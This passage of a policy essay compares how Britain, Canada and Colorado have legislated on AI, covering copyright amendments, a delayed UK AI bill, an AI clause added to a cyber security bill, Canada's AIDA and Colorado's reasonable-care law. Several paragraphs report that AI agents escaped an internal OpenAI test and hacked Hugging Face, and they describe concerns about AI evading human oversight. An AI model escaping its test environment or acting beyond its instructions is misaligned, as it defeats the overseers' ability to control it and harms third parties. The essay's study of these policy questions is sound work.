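They did not choose a replacement because they thought there was no consensus and too little evidence about how copyright affects AI development in Britain. They accepted that greater transparency would help copyright owners, but proposed to work with industry on best practice and watch how disclosure rules worked in other countries. Their firmest proposal was to remove a separate protection, dating from 1988, for works that a computer generates without a human author.

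Ministers do not appear to have announced a final policy since then. As of December 2026, the Act still places no transparency duty on AI developers, and the committee's one-year deadline ends in March 2027.

### Why one amendment passed and the other failed

An obvious explanation is that amendment suits a clearly defined wrong with a ready remedy, and works badly when policy is unsettled and a consultation is still open. The intimate-image offence fits the first description. It needed only a few definitions, some already in the 2003 Act, and relied on the existing police, prosecutors and courts. Kidron's duty needed a new enforcement system, technical rules for disclosure and a way to deal with companies that train their models abroad. The open consultation also gave ministers a respectable reason to refuse it.

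But the offence was less settled than this suggests. Owen told peers that only three years earlier the Law Commission had considered the harm from creating these images too slight to justify a crime. The difference now was that the governing party had promised to ban them. The remedy was also less ready than it looked, since a new offence does little without enforcement. Owen cited figures from the charity Refuge showing that prosecutors charged only 4% of offenders in recorded cases of image-based abuse in 2023.

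Ministers disagreed with Owen only over the "reasonable excuse" defence, and peers defeated them on it by a larger margin than Kidron ever achieved. The Commons put the defence back, and Owen got a review, much as Kidron got a report. The defence was as narrow a subject as the rest of the offence, so narrowness can't explain the different result.

Ministers' willingness to legislate explains more than unsettled policy does. Policy on chatbots was just as unsettled when ministers added the power over AI-generated content to the Crime and Policing Bill, but that clause became law because the government had written it. During the copyright dispute, the Conservative peer Lord Forsyth asked why ministers would not take a similar power, which they could use later if they chose. Baroness Jones replied that their existing powers were sufficient. Forsyth also pointed out that the government had been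 less anxious about prejudging a consultation when it put VAT on school fees.

So an amendment can pass while policy is unsettled, if ministers want it, but unsettled policy limits how much the amendment can contain. Parliament could write a complete offence of creating intimate images, whereas for chatbots it could only let ministers write the rules later. If Kidron had won, ministers would still have had to decide how much developers must disclose and who would check. Four cases from two bills are too few to prove this. A useful next step would be to check how often peers got more than a review when they proposed narrow amendments that ministers opposed throughout.

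### What the defeats achieved

Kidron's supporters can reply that the defeats forced the government into a commitment that its consultation had not produced. Ministers usually face no legal deadline for acting on a consultation and can put off an awkward decision for years. The Act gave them a deadline, a list of subjects and a duty to make proposals on each. The government accepted in its report that the debate on the bill had "resulted in the commitments" it was fulfilling. In the Commons on 22 May 2025, the Conservative MP Sir Julian Lewis suggested that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, might not have offered so much without the Lords' persistence, and Kyle acknowledged the point. Lewis (2025) reproduces the exchange in *DSIT*.

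It is harder to say whether the Lords or the consultation persuaded ministers to give up the opt-out. Kidron believed ministers had kept it as their preferred option until the Lords spoke out. But most respondents to the consultation also rejected it, and SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026) describes the opposition from the creative industries as overwhelming. Ministers heard the same complaint from both in the same months, so either might have been enough.

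The commitment was also weaker than the creative industries wanted, because it required ministers to make proposals but not to reach a decision. Ministers could meet it by proposing to gather more evidence. Section 135 did not require the government to choose an option in its impact assessment either, and the published assessment favoured none. When a peer asked whether it met the section's requirements, a minister answered on 28 April 2026 that the section had required an assessment of each of the four options, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

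## The UK's unpublished AI bill and the AI clause added to a cyber bill

While ministers were asking peers to wait for a policy on copyright, they were putting off a larger AI law of their own. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for new laws, made a similar commitment. By December 2026 ministers had published neither a bill nor a draft.

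In October 2026, ministers tabled a clause on AI for a cyber security bill that had already been in Parliament for eleven months. The clause would give them some of the powers over developers that supporters of an AI bill had been asking for.

### Two years without a text

The promised law would have been the first in Britain aimed at frontier models themselves. Ministers would normally have consulted first, but they do not seem to have done so. In a short Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander asked her own government when it would launch a consultation, and another Labour peer, Lord Watson, asked why ministers had dropped the commitment (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The King's Speech of May 2026 had not mentioned an AI bill, though it did include a regulating for growth bill, which would let businesses test new products under controlled conditions in what are known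 as sandboxes.

For frontier models, Britain relies mainly on the AI Security Institute, a government unit of more than 100 technical specialists that tests new models before and after release. Baroness Lloyd, the minister who replied to the debate, said the institute had tested over 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings.

This testing is voluntary. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to MPs, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), described weeks of work with AI companies and the US government to keep the institute's access to models before release. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, pointed out in June that a future government could also close the institute overnight because it has no basis in statute. He had proposed a private member's bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill did poorly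 in the ballot for debating time.

### What people mean by an AI bill

Peers from several parties called for legislation in the June debate, but they wanted different laws. Lord Holmes, the Conservative who had secured the debate, wanted one Act that would apply principles such as transparency and accountability to AI in every sector. Lord Harper, also a Conservative, preferred a short Act requiring existing regulators to follow such principles, with no new regulator. Tarassenko's bill dealt only with the institute.

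In September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called instead for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses of AI and strong penalties. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, and these problems can arise even with ordinary software.

The committee also objected that developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. For example, if an employer buys a tool for screening job applications and it marks down applicants from ethnic minorities, the employer may be liable, though only the developer can find out why and fix it. The committee wanted the law to place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Such a law would cover far more companies than the handful that Labour's manifesto proposed to regulate.

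The campaign group ControlAI has gone further than any of these critics by writing its own clauses. According to Watson, more than 100 parliamentarians have joined its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful models. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* concerns artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans. The bill would require ministers to list "precursor skills", abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence, such as breaking into computer systems independently.

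AI agents had already done that by the summer of 2026. Rough describes how agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from an internal test, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a machine learning company. On a plain reading of ControlAI's definition, then, at least one existing model already has a precursor skill, which may well be what ControlAI intends. Readers can notice this only because ControlAI has published its definition, and nobody can check the government's idea of "the most powerful AI models" in the same way.

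Two peers in the June debate also proposed ways to prepare a bill. The Liberal Democrat Lord McNally wanted a pre-legislative committee of both Houses, like the one he sat on for the Communications Act 2003. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission followed by a green paper and a white paper, and contrasted this with "a hurried piece of emergency legislation". Her model was the Warnock committee on human embryology, which reported in 1984 and led to an Act in 1990.

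A commission that took six years to produce an Act would be much too slow for frontier AI. Harper was already worried that Parliament would repeat the history of the Online Safety Act and still be discussing its AI law in seven years. McNally's committee would be quicker, but it would need proposals to examine, and ministers had none to give it.

### Why ministers waited

Lloyd mainly argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the law should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. In January the government had written to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI.

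There is a good case for having existing regulators oversee AI in their own sectors. A hospital and a bank may use software built on the same model, but a health regulator already understands the danger of a missed tumour, and a financial regulator already understands the harm of an unfair refusal of credit. A single AI regulator would have to learn both subjects.

The argument for regulating AI at the point of use is much weaker for dangers that appear before anyone uses a model in a particular sector. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation, so there was no hospital or bank whose regulator could have stepped in. Alexander and Watson had argued in June for rules at the point of development. Lloyd had said only that *most* systems should be regulated at the point of use, which leaves room for exceptions, and the manifesto had promised an exception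 for a handful of companies. When Harper asked Lloyd why the government had changed its approach, she repeated the general argument, which did not explain why the government had dropped the exception.

Some peers thought the greater danger was too much regulation. Lord Young, a Conservative, argued that red tape would put Britain at a disadvantage and favour large companies that can afford compliance departments. Smith (2026), in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that Britain has a lot to lose if companies hold back their models, because it has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. Smith cites research which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

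These figures are weak evidence of what an AI bill would do. Britain had no law on frontier models, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU has an AI Act, but its figure is only four percentage points higher, and other EU laws may account for some of the difference.

Ministers may also have disagreed. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported on 8 October that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. By then Andy Burnham had become prime minister, and the government had given Narayan a bigger job with a place at Cabinet meetings. In August, ministers had not ruled out putting pre-release testing of frontier models into law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

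#### International principles first

On 30 November Burnham gave a further reason to wait. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He told the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister, that day that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the agreement he wants other countries to join. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact"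 on AI during its 2027 G20 presidency.

This makes some sense if the most capable models come from abroad. Britain can set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but it has much less control over what a company builds in California. Other countries would also find it easier to adopt shared standards than to copy a British Act.

But this is a reason to delay passing the Act, and drafting could start now. A published draft might help the negotiations by showing other governments what "independent experts can check" would mean as a legal duty. Burnham's argument is also hard to reconcile with his government's request to Parliament a month earlier for powers over AI companies anywhere in the world.

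### A cyber bill without AI

Ministers asked for those powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, health and drinking water, to protect their computer systems, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that they would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours of learning about it and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

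The government prepared the main bill slowly and fairly openly. In Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026), the minister refers to a 2022 consultation and meetings with industry. Ministers announced the bill in the 2024 King's Speech and described its contents in the UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* (2025). The later dates below come mostly from the bill's official page, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

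| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Policy statement | April 2025 |
| Introduction in the Commons | 12 November 2025 |
| Commons committee stage | February 2026 |
| Commons report stage and third reading | 16 June 2026 |
| Lords second reading | 14 July 2026 |
| Lords committee stage begins | 1 September 2026 |
| Ministers say they are considering changes on AI | 12 October 2026 |
| Ministers table the AI amendment | 19 October 2026 |
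| Commons considers the Lords amendments | 24 November 2026 |

#### Eight months of proposals

People outside government had noticed the gap on AI early. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, sent MPs proposals for AI amendments in January.

On 5 February the Conservative frontbencher Ben Spencer moved an amendment to the clause on reporting incidents, which TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) reproduces. It referred to failures of "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning" that were new to the sector. It also covered near misses, where someone had prevented or reduced the damage. Spencer withdrew the amendment after the minister replied that the bill was technology-neutral.

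Lloyd gave the same defence in June, saying the rules would stay up to date because they required organisations to manage every kind of hazard without listing the risks of particular technologies. This approach makes sense for duties to protect a system. A hospital locked out of its patient records needs working backups whether the attacker was a criminal or an AI agent. The approach makes less sense for reporting, because a regulator has to ask about AI to find out whether it is causing new kinds of failure.

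MPs proposed a more drastic measure at report stage. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have given ministers last-resort powers in an AI emergency and required reports on possible causes, including AI systems that could "escape human oversight". Other proposals that day dealt with foreign influence. MPs voted 255 to 77 against one that called for a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the Lords without a clause on AI.

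In a debate on the bill transcribed by Westminster Brief, the government defended the narrow scope of the existing regulations, calling them "a targeted security intervention" and saying it regulated only where it had to. After the Lords second reading, Howse (2026) reported in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* that parliamentarians thought the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it".

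Peers then proposed amendments to cover AI. UK Parliament's *Running list of all amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that in August Baroness Kidron and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's scope. A later list from UK Parliament includes a clause by Clement-Jones on standards, inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security Institute. In early September, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that peers also wanted an emergency power to shut down AI systems.

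### From an announcement to a clause in a week

On 12 October Narayan told MPs that the government was considering how the bill could protect essential services against AI cyber attacks and loss of control. Ministers used "loss of control" to mean autonomous AI systems evading human oversight, as the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who had warned of the same danger in similar words.

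Narayan's first example of a possible change was a way to identify and report near misses, as Spencer had proposed in February. Narayan promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

The government tabled its amendment seven days (five working days) later. Clearing and tabling a government amendment normally takes at least ten working days, so either officials had started the process before Narayan said the government was considering changes, or ministers shortened it. In both cases, people who first learned of the plan on 12 October had almost no time to influence the wording.

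#### Whom the clause reaches

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way for the government to learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. But Smith describes the same clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to test their own models, and penalise those that refuse.

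Both descriptions can be true, because ministers can take a broad power for a narrow purpose. But a later minister could use the same power for other purposes.

Smith explains how a foreign developer could come within the law. A British electricity company that is already under the cyber rules might, for example, use an American developer's model to decide how to route power. The developer could now count as one of the company's critical suppliers, and ministers could then require the developer to test the model. Smith adds that the same could happen to the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. That developer may not know that the company is using its model.

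So the clause keeps the government's preference for regulating AI where it is used, but also reaches the companies that build the models, through their customers. A developer with no customers among Britain's essential services would seem to fall outside the clause, even if its models were very capable. The largest developers probably have such customers, so the clause may cover many of the most advanced models.

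The cyber bill's subject, the security of networks and information systems, also limits what an amendment can do. An amendment could not create the Joint Committee on Human Rights' protections against discrimination, or deal with a model that helps someone design a virus. The promised AI bill could have covered both.

The government plans to make regulations under the clause and to consult industry. Until the regulations are made, developers may not know which tests ministers want or whether they must run them before releasing a model. The consultation comes after Parliament has debated the power, as with the power over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act.

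### How much scrutiny the clause received

Smith complained on 24 October that ministers had "quietly" tabled the clause at the last main stage for amendments, and that the coming Monday would probably be the only real chance for either House to examine it. Peers would have had the text for one week by then.

She was a little too pessimistic about the Commons. MPs considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, 36 days after the government tabled the clause, so they had time to read it and take advice. But no committee takes evidence on an amendment at that stage.

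The rest of the bill had received much closer attention. The Commons committee held seven sittings in February and received nearly 40 written submissions from companies such as Microsoft and National Grid and from campaigners. In July two Lords committees reported on the bill, one on constitutional questions and one on the powers it gave ministers. The government responded to the second with amendments. The AI clause gave ministers some of the widest powers in the bill, but it did not exist until after these stages, when Parliament would normally have examined such powers most closely.

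Ministers can answer that AI was developing too fast for the usual process. Narayan told MPs that frontier agents were increasingly able to act on their own, and that the government had to be ready for serious incidents. The cyber bill was already in Parliament, while a separate AI bill would have had to wait for a later session, and two King's Speeches had already passed without one. Had ministers left the cyber bill unchanged, they might have waited years for another suitable bill. They can also say that the details would get proper attention in the consultation on the regulations.

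I think the argument about speed justifies some kind of late amendment.

It explains the timing less well, because Spencer's amendment on near misses had been before the government for more than eight months. If ministers had taken it up in February, MPs could have questioned witnesses about the wording, and the Lords committee on delegated powers could have reported on it.

Ministers changed their minds between June and October, most likely because of that summer's agent incidents. Narayan's statement refers to AI agents acting beyond their instructions, and ministers had turned down similar ideas before the incidents. Pressure in Parliament probably mattered too, since the clause resembles what peers had been proposing in September. A researcher using Russell and colleagues' method might well trace the clause to Parliament, but the same peers had made much the same complaint in July without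 success.

Other critics thought the government was still doing too little. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, asked whether the October pledges went far enough. On 16 November the Lords National Resilience Committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation and said that the government "appears complacent". The bill had by then been in development for more than five years, as Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, but it still needed a major addition in its last weeks.

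On 30 November, after the Commons had considered the Lords amendments, the government promised to table another amendment. The promise followed a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham suspected AI tools had made possible. The amendment would commit ministers to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. A review is a sensible thing to add so late because it gives ministers time to work out the answer before they legislate, whereas the AI clause gave them the power first.

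At the end of November the bill was still not law. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

### Whether waiting or amending did better

The promised AI bill is a poor test of consulting first, because ministers did not publish proposals that anyone could answer. They promised a law on frontier AI, put it off and then moved towards a different policy. The Law Commissions, by contrast, spent three years consulting people about self-driving vehicles and revised their scheme in response. Ministers published no AI bill in more than two years, while amendment produced a clause in a week. Their failure to legislate shows the disadvantages of delay, but it is very little evidence about the value of consultation.

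The amendment's success is also easy to exaggerate, because even once the bill becomes law, ministers will have to make regulations before developers know their detailed duties. The government's record with such powers is not encouraging. Rough noted in October that it had yet to use the AI powers in the Crime and Policing Act. A fair comparison would measure the time until developers have to do something differently, and neither route had required that by the end of November.

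Still, the cyber bill gave ministers a way to respond to events, which the AI bill could not do without a text. The 2022 consultation and the months in Parliament had settled who counted as an operator of an essential service, how quickly companies must report incidents and which regulators would enforce the rules, so ministers could add a clause on AI without having to build a new system. They had much less to work with on frontier models, where the difficult questions are which models to cover, what a useful test looks like and who should run it.

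Publishing a draft AI bill would have been a reasonable start on those questions, especially as the bill had repeatedly missed a place in the session's programme. Drafting it would have taken scarce time from Parliamentary Counsel, and the incidents of summer 2026 would probably have made parts of it out of date. But McNally's joint committee would have had a text to examine, and developers could have pointed out definitions that did not work. When ministers decided in October that they needed a clause quickly, officials could have borrowed wording that people outside government had already criticised.

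## Canada and Colorado: bills written first and consulted on afterwards

Canada and Colorado both wrote a bill first and held most of their consultation afterwards, whereas Britain never published a text of its promised AI bill. The Canadian government introduced a general AI bill in June 2022, and it died in Parliament two and a half years later. Colorado's legislature passed its law in May 2024, within weeks of introduction, then argued about it for two years and replaced it before it took effect.

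### Canada's bill and its missing definition

Bill C-27, introduced on 16 June 2022, contained three proposed Acts: one on consumer privacy, one creating a tribunal for privacy cases, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA surprised Canadian AI researchers and practitioners, according to *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025). The department responsible held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it. The 30 round tables it held in 2018 were on a charter for the whole digital economy.

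*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) summarises the original duties. Anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran a "high-impact" AI system would have had to look for risks of harm or biased output, reduce them and check that the measures worked. They would also have had to publish a description of the system and report material harm to the government.

The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to regulations that nobody had written. In a debate recorded on openparliament.ca, one MP complained of "a great deal of tautology" because the bill defined a high-impact system as one that met the criteria for a high-impact system. A company that sold software for ranking job applicants, for example, could learn from the bill what it would have to do if the software was high-impact, but not whether it was.

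François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, said this flexibility was deliberate. He said Canada's existing privacy law had lasted 20 years because it relied on principles (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2023). That is a good reason to be flexible about how companies manage risks, but a weaker reason to leave open which companies have to manage them.

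Critics also objected that the AI commissioner who would enforce the law would depend on the minister, whose department had the job of promoting the AI industry.

#### Three hundred meetings

When MPs asked about consultation, Champagne (2023) sent them a list of 314 meetings on the bill and related issues. The first took place a week after the bill was introduced. Fifteen were with Microsoft alone. Andrew Clement, a University of Toronto professor cited by Brandusescu and Sieber, counted only nine with civil society groups.

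The Law Commissions held about as many meetings on self-driving vehicles as Canada held on its AI bill, but they held them before there was a bill and published the replies they received. Canadians who were not invited to a meeting had no similar record to respond to.

The Hill Times' *AI bill ‘democratically illegitimate’ and litigation ‘likely’ without proper consultations* reported that critics, including the Assembly of First Nations, expected the bill to end up in court. Champagne's parliamentary secretary, Ryan Turnbull, replied that after the bill passed, the government would hold two more years of consultations on the regulations, which would have set many of the practical details.

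### Amendments that nobody could read

Champagne opened the committee's hearings on 26 September 2023 by announcing a series of amendments. He had no legal text to show, because ministers normally table amendments when a committee goes through a bill clause by clause, after witnesses have testified. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party liked many of the ideas but asked how witnesses could respond to them.

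Two days later the committee met to hear the privacy commissioner. Opposition members stopped the hearing right after his opening remarks and passed a motion demanding the amendments, according to Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023). The committee received the AI text on 28 November, 63 days after the minister announced it.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) set out the changes in an annex to the minister's letter. "High-impact" would now cover seven classes of use:

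- decisions about employment
- decisions about who gets a service, and at what price
- identifying people, or judging their behaviour or state of mind, from biometric data
- moderating and ranking online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- police work

Ministers could change the list later by regulation. The department also gave developers and operators separate duties and moved investigative powers from the minister to the commissioner.

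The amendments added duties for *general-purpose systems*, AI designed for many fields and purposes. Before releasing one, a company would have had to assess the harm it could foreseeably do, take measures against that harm, test those measures, and have a third party check its compliance. It would also have had to make its best efforts to ensure that people could recognise AI-generated text, images and sound. The duties would have covered frontier models and many weaker ones, because the definition set no threshold of capability. They would have applied only once a company put a system on the market, so they would not have covered an accident during internal testing, like the Hugging Face attack, if the model was still unreleased.

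Some of these changes fixed flaws in the first draft. Companies reading a draft bill would probably have pointed out that it did not say what "high-impact" meant and that developers could not control what their customers did. The new powers for the commissioner were a concession to critics. The duties for general-purpose systems were mainly a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five months after the bill's introduction, so earlier consultation would probably not have produced them.

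The amendments were hard to examine. In December, 12 organisations and 18 individuals signed OpenMedia's *Formal request to send AIDA back for full public consultation and redrafting* (2023). They said the 38-page package of amendments and explanation rivalled the original bill in size, and that many witnesses had already used their chance to appear. Others had split their time between privacy and an AI law that was about to change. The committee kept hearing witnesses until 14 February 2024, so later witnesses had the text, but the signatories wanted it to restart the AI hearings and invite the earlier ones back.

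The new text also led to new arguments, because it listed classes and the original bill had listed none. In proceedings on openparliament.ca, one speaker objected to the class on online content. The minister had presented it as a way to tackle bias, but the speaker said the department's most senior official had told a business breakfast that it was aimed at misinformation.

### Where the 935 days went

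Bill C-27 was before Parliament for 935 days. Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* and Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform* (2025) show what happened to the bill in that time.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to second reading vote | 16 June 2022 – 24 April 2023 | 312 |
| Wait for the committee to start | to 26 September 2023 | 155 |
| Hearings | to 14 February 2024 | 141 |
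| Wait for clause-by-clause review | to 8 April 2024 | 54 |
| Clause-by-clause review | to 29 May 2024 | 51 |
| Pause, until Parliament's session ended | to 6 January 2025 | 222 |

An obvious explanation is that the bill died because late consultation produced so many amendments that the committee ran out of time. Brandusescu and Sieber similarly argue that the government's missed opportunities, including the lack of consultation, delayed the Act until it died.

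The dates support this only in part. Half of the bill's time in Parliament had passed before the committee held its first hearing, and the government controlled much of that time. The committee also kept working while it waited for the AI amendments, because it had planned to hear about privacy first.

The strongest evidence against the overload theory is that the committee almost certainly never reached AIDA, which was in clause 39. It began with clause 2, in the privacy part, and had considered only 11 amendments when it paused. One of the main disputes was over the privacy tribunal. The committee got stuck on the privacy part even though that part was much better prepared than AIDA, having grown out of the 2018 consultation and an earlier bill from 2020.

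AIDA may still have hurt the bill's chances, because it took up hearing time and gave MPs another reason to distrust the whole bill. According to a summary on openparliament.ca, the Conservatives moved to split the bill into three, and the Liberals called the motion a filibuster. The privacy law might have had a better chance if the government had introduced AIDA separately, but most of AIDA's text would still have needed replacing.

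#### Minority government and prorogation

The Liberals did not have a majority in the Commons, so, as IT World Canada reported, opposition parties controlled the committee and could force Champagne to produce his amendments. A majority government could probably have passed the bill in 2024. But the opposition parties did not act together. When clause-by-clause review was due to begin, a Conservative moved to hold extra hearings on productivity. Members from the New Democratic Party and the Bloc Québécois spoke against the motion, and the committee rejected it by seven votes to four, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*, so there was still a majority for proceeding with the bill at that point.

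Prorogation, the formal end of a parliamentary session, killed the bill and several others on 6 January 2025. The Wire Report's *Four cyber bills dead as Parliament prorogued* (2025) describes one that a minister had hoped to finish the month before. The timing was bad luck, but the bill had spent two and a half years in Parliament, and the longer a bill takes to pass, the more likely it is to be interrupted.

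#### What Canada has done since

Canada still has no general AI law. In its "AI for All" strategy of 4 June 2026, the government chose narrower measures on privacy, deepfakes, online safety and particular sectors, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting an American AI risk framework to Canada. Eleven days later, ministers introduced a new privacy bill, C-36, which would give people rights over automated decisions and allow fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites law professor Michael Geist's estimate that the bill will not take effect until about 2030. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* that the government also introduced a bill to keep children under 16 off social media.

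None of these measures replaces AIDA's duties on general-purpose systems. Champagne warned in his November 2023 letter that failing to pass AIDA would leave AI systems unregulated "for many more years", and so far he has been right.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems used in important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home, a place in education or medical treatment. Developers of these "high-risk" systems and the organisations using them had to take reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the other main duties, including risk-management programmes, impact assessments, notices to consumers, and rights to correct data and appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. It applied to a frontier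 model only if somebody used the model for one of these important decisions.

Reasonable care is an old legal idea with no fixed list of steps. Suppose a landlord buys software that scores tenants, and the software marks down applicants from one ethnic group because of where they used to live. The attorney general would have asked whether a careful developer would have tested for this, and whether a careful landlord would have checked the results. Supporters could say that such a duty adapts to new technology. Companies objected that they could not tell in advance how much testing was enough.

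Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 despite reservations. He asked legislators to revisit it in 2025, before it was due to take effect in February 2026, which effectively scheduled the main consultation for after enactment.

### Two years of repairs

A task force studied possible changes and reported in early 2025, but that year's regular session ended without agreement. Polis then called a special session, partly to consider amending the law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that several competing bills failed there before legislators agreed at the last minute to postpone the law to 30 June 2026. Government Technology reported that this was the only change to the AI law they managed to pass that session.

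In October 2025 Polis set up a working group, which published a proposal in mid-March 2026. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the original law on constitutional grounds, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It followed the working group's proposal almost word for word, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

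The legislature spent less than two weeks on the replacement and handled it hardly more carefully than the original. But Colorado fixed its law only after it switched to consulting first. The working group had negotiated for months, and its proposal had been public for about six weeks before introduction, much like a British draft bill.

#### What the new law requires

SB 26-189 drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. It covers *automated decision-making technology* that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, for instance by scoring or ranking them. The news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) describes the main duties. Developers must tell their customers a system's purpose, its known limits and the kinds of data they trained it on. An organisation using the system must tell people about it beforehand. If a decision goes against someone,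 the organisation must explain it within 30 days, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, companies have 60 days to correct a violation, unless it was knowing or repeated.

In the landlord example, a rejected applicant would now get an explanation and could ask for a person to review the decision. But the new law no longer requires the developer or the landlord to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination before anyone applies. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but someone has to suspect discrimination before they can sue, and a single applicant cannot see a pattern across thousands of decisions. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, complained in *Colorado Legislature Again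 Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

Colorado's 2024 Act never took effect, and as of early December 2026 its replacement is not yet in force. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) confirmed in late November that the replacement starts on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had warned in May that xAI's lawsuit might still delay it. Even without another delay, companies' first duties will begin more than two and a half years after the 2024 Act was passed.

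### Pressure from industry and Washington

Colorado may have replaced its first AI law for reasons other than late consultation. Companies lobbied against the law, and the Trump administration opposed state AI laws and threatened to withhold federal money from states over their AI policies. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the replacement to scrutiny from the federal government and the governor.

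The order of events helps to separate these causes. Polis had doubts in May 2024, eight months before Donald Trump returned to office, so federal pressure did not create them. The working group published its proposal before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain the content of the new law. It may well explain how quickly the law passed, since a court had just blocked the old law, which was due to take effect in two months. The EU's agreement to delay its own AI duties, which Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions, came in May 2026, too late to have influenced a proposal published in March.

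The effects of industry pressure are harder to separate from those of late consultation. If companies objected mainly to unclear wording, earlier consultation could have fixed it. If they objected to having a duty of care at all, consultation would have started the same dispute sooner, and the legislature might have passed a weaker law in 2024 or none. The replacement removed the duty instead of defining it more precisely, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about policy. But companies might have accepted a clearer duty in 2024, when they had less support from Washington.

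Colorado and Canada also differed in what would happen if nobody agreed. In Canada, delay meant no law, so opponents of AIDA could wait. In Colorado, the Act would take effect on a fixed date unless legislators changed it, so its opponents had to negotiate or go to court. Coloradans are about to get a narrower law than the one they were promised, while Canadians have no equivalent. For anyone who thinks some rules are better than none, this favours legislating first, as long as the legislature can accept the disruption to companies. Companies in Colorado had to prepare for a start date that moved from February 2026 to June 2026 and then to January 2027, and for duties that changed in the meantime.

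### The case for starting with a text

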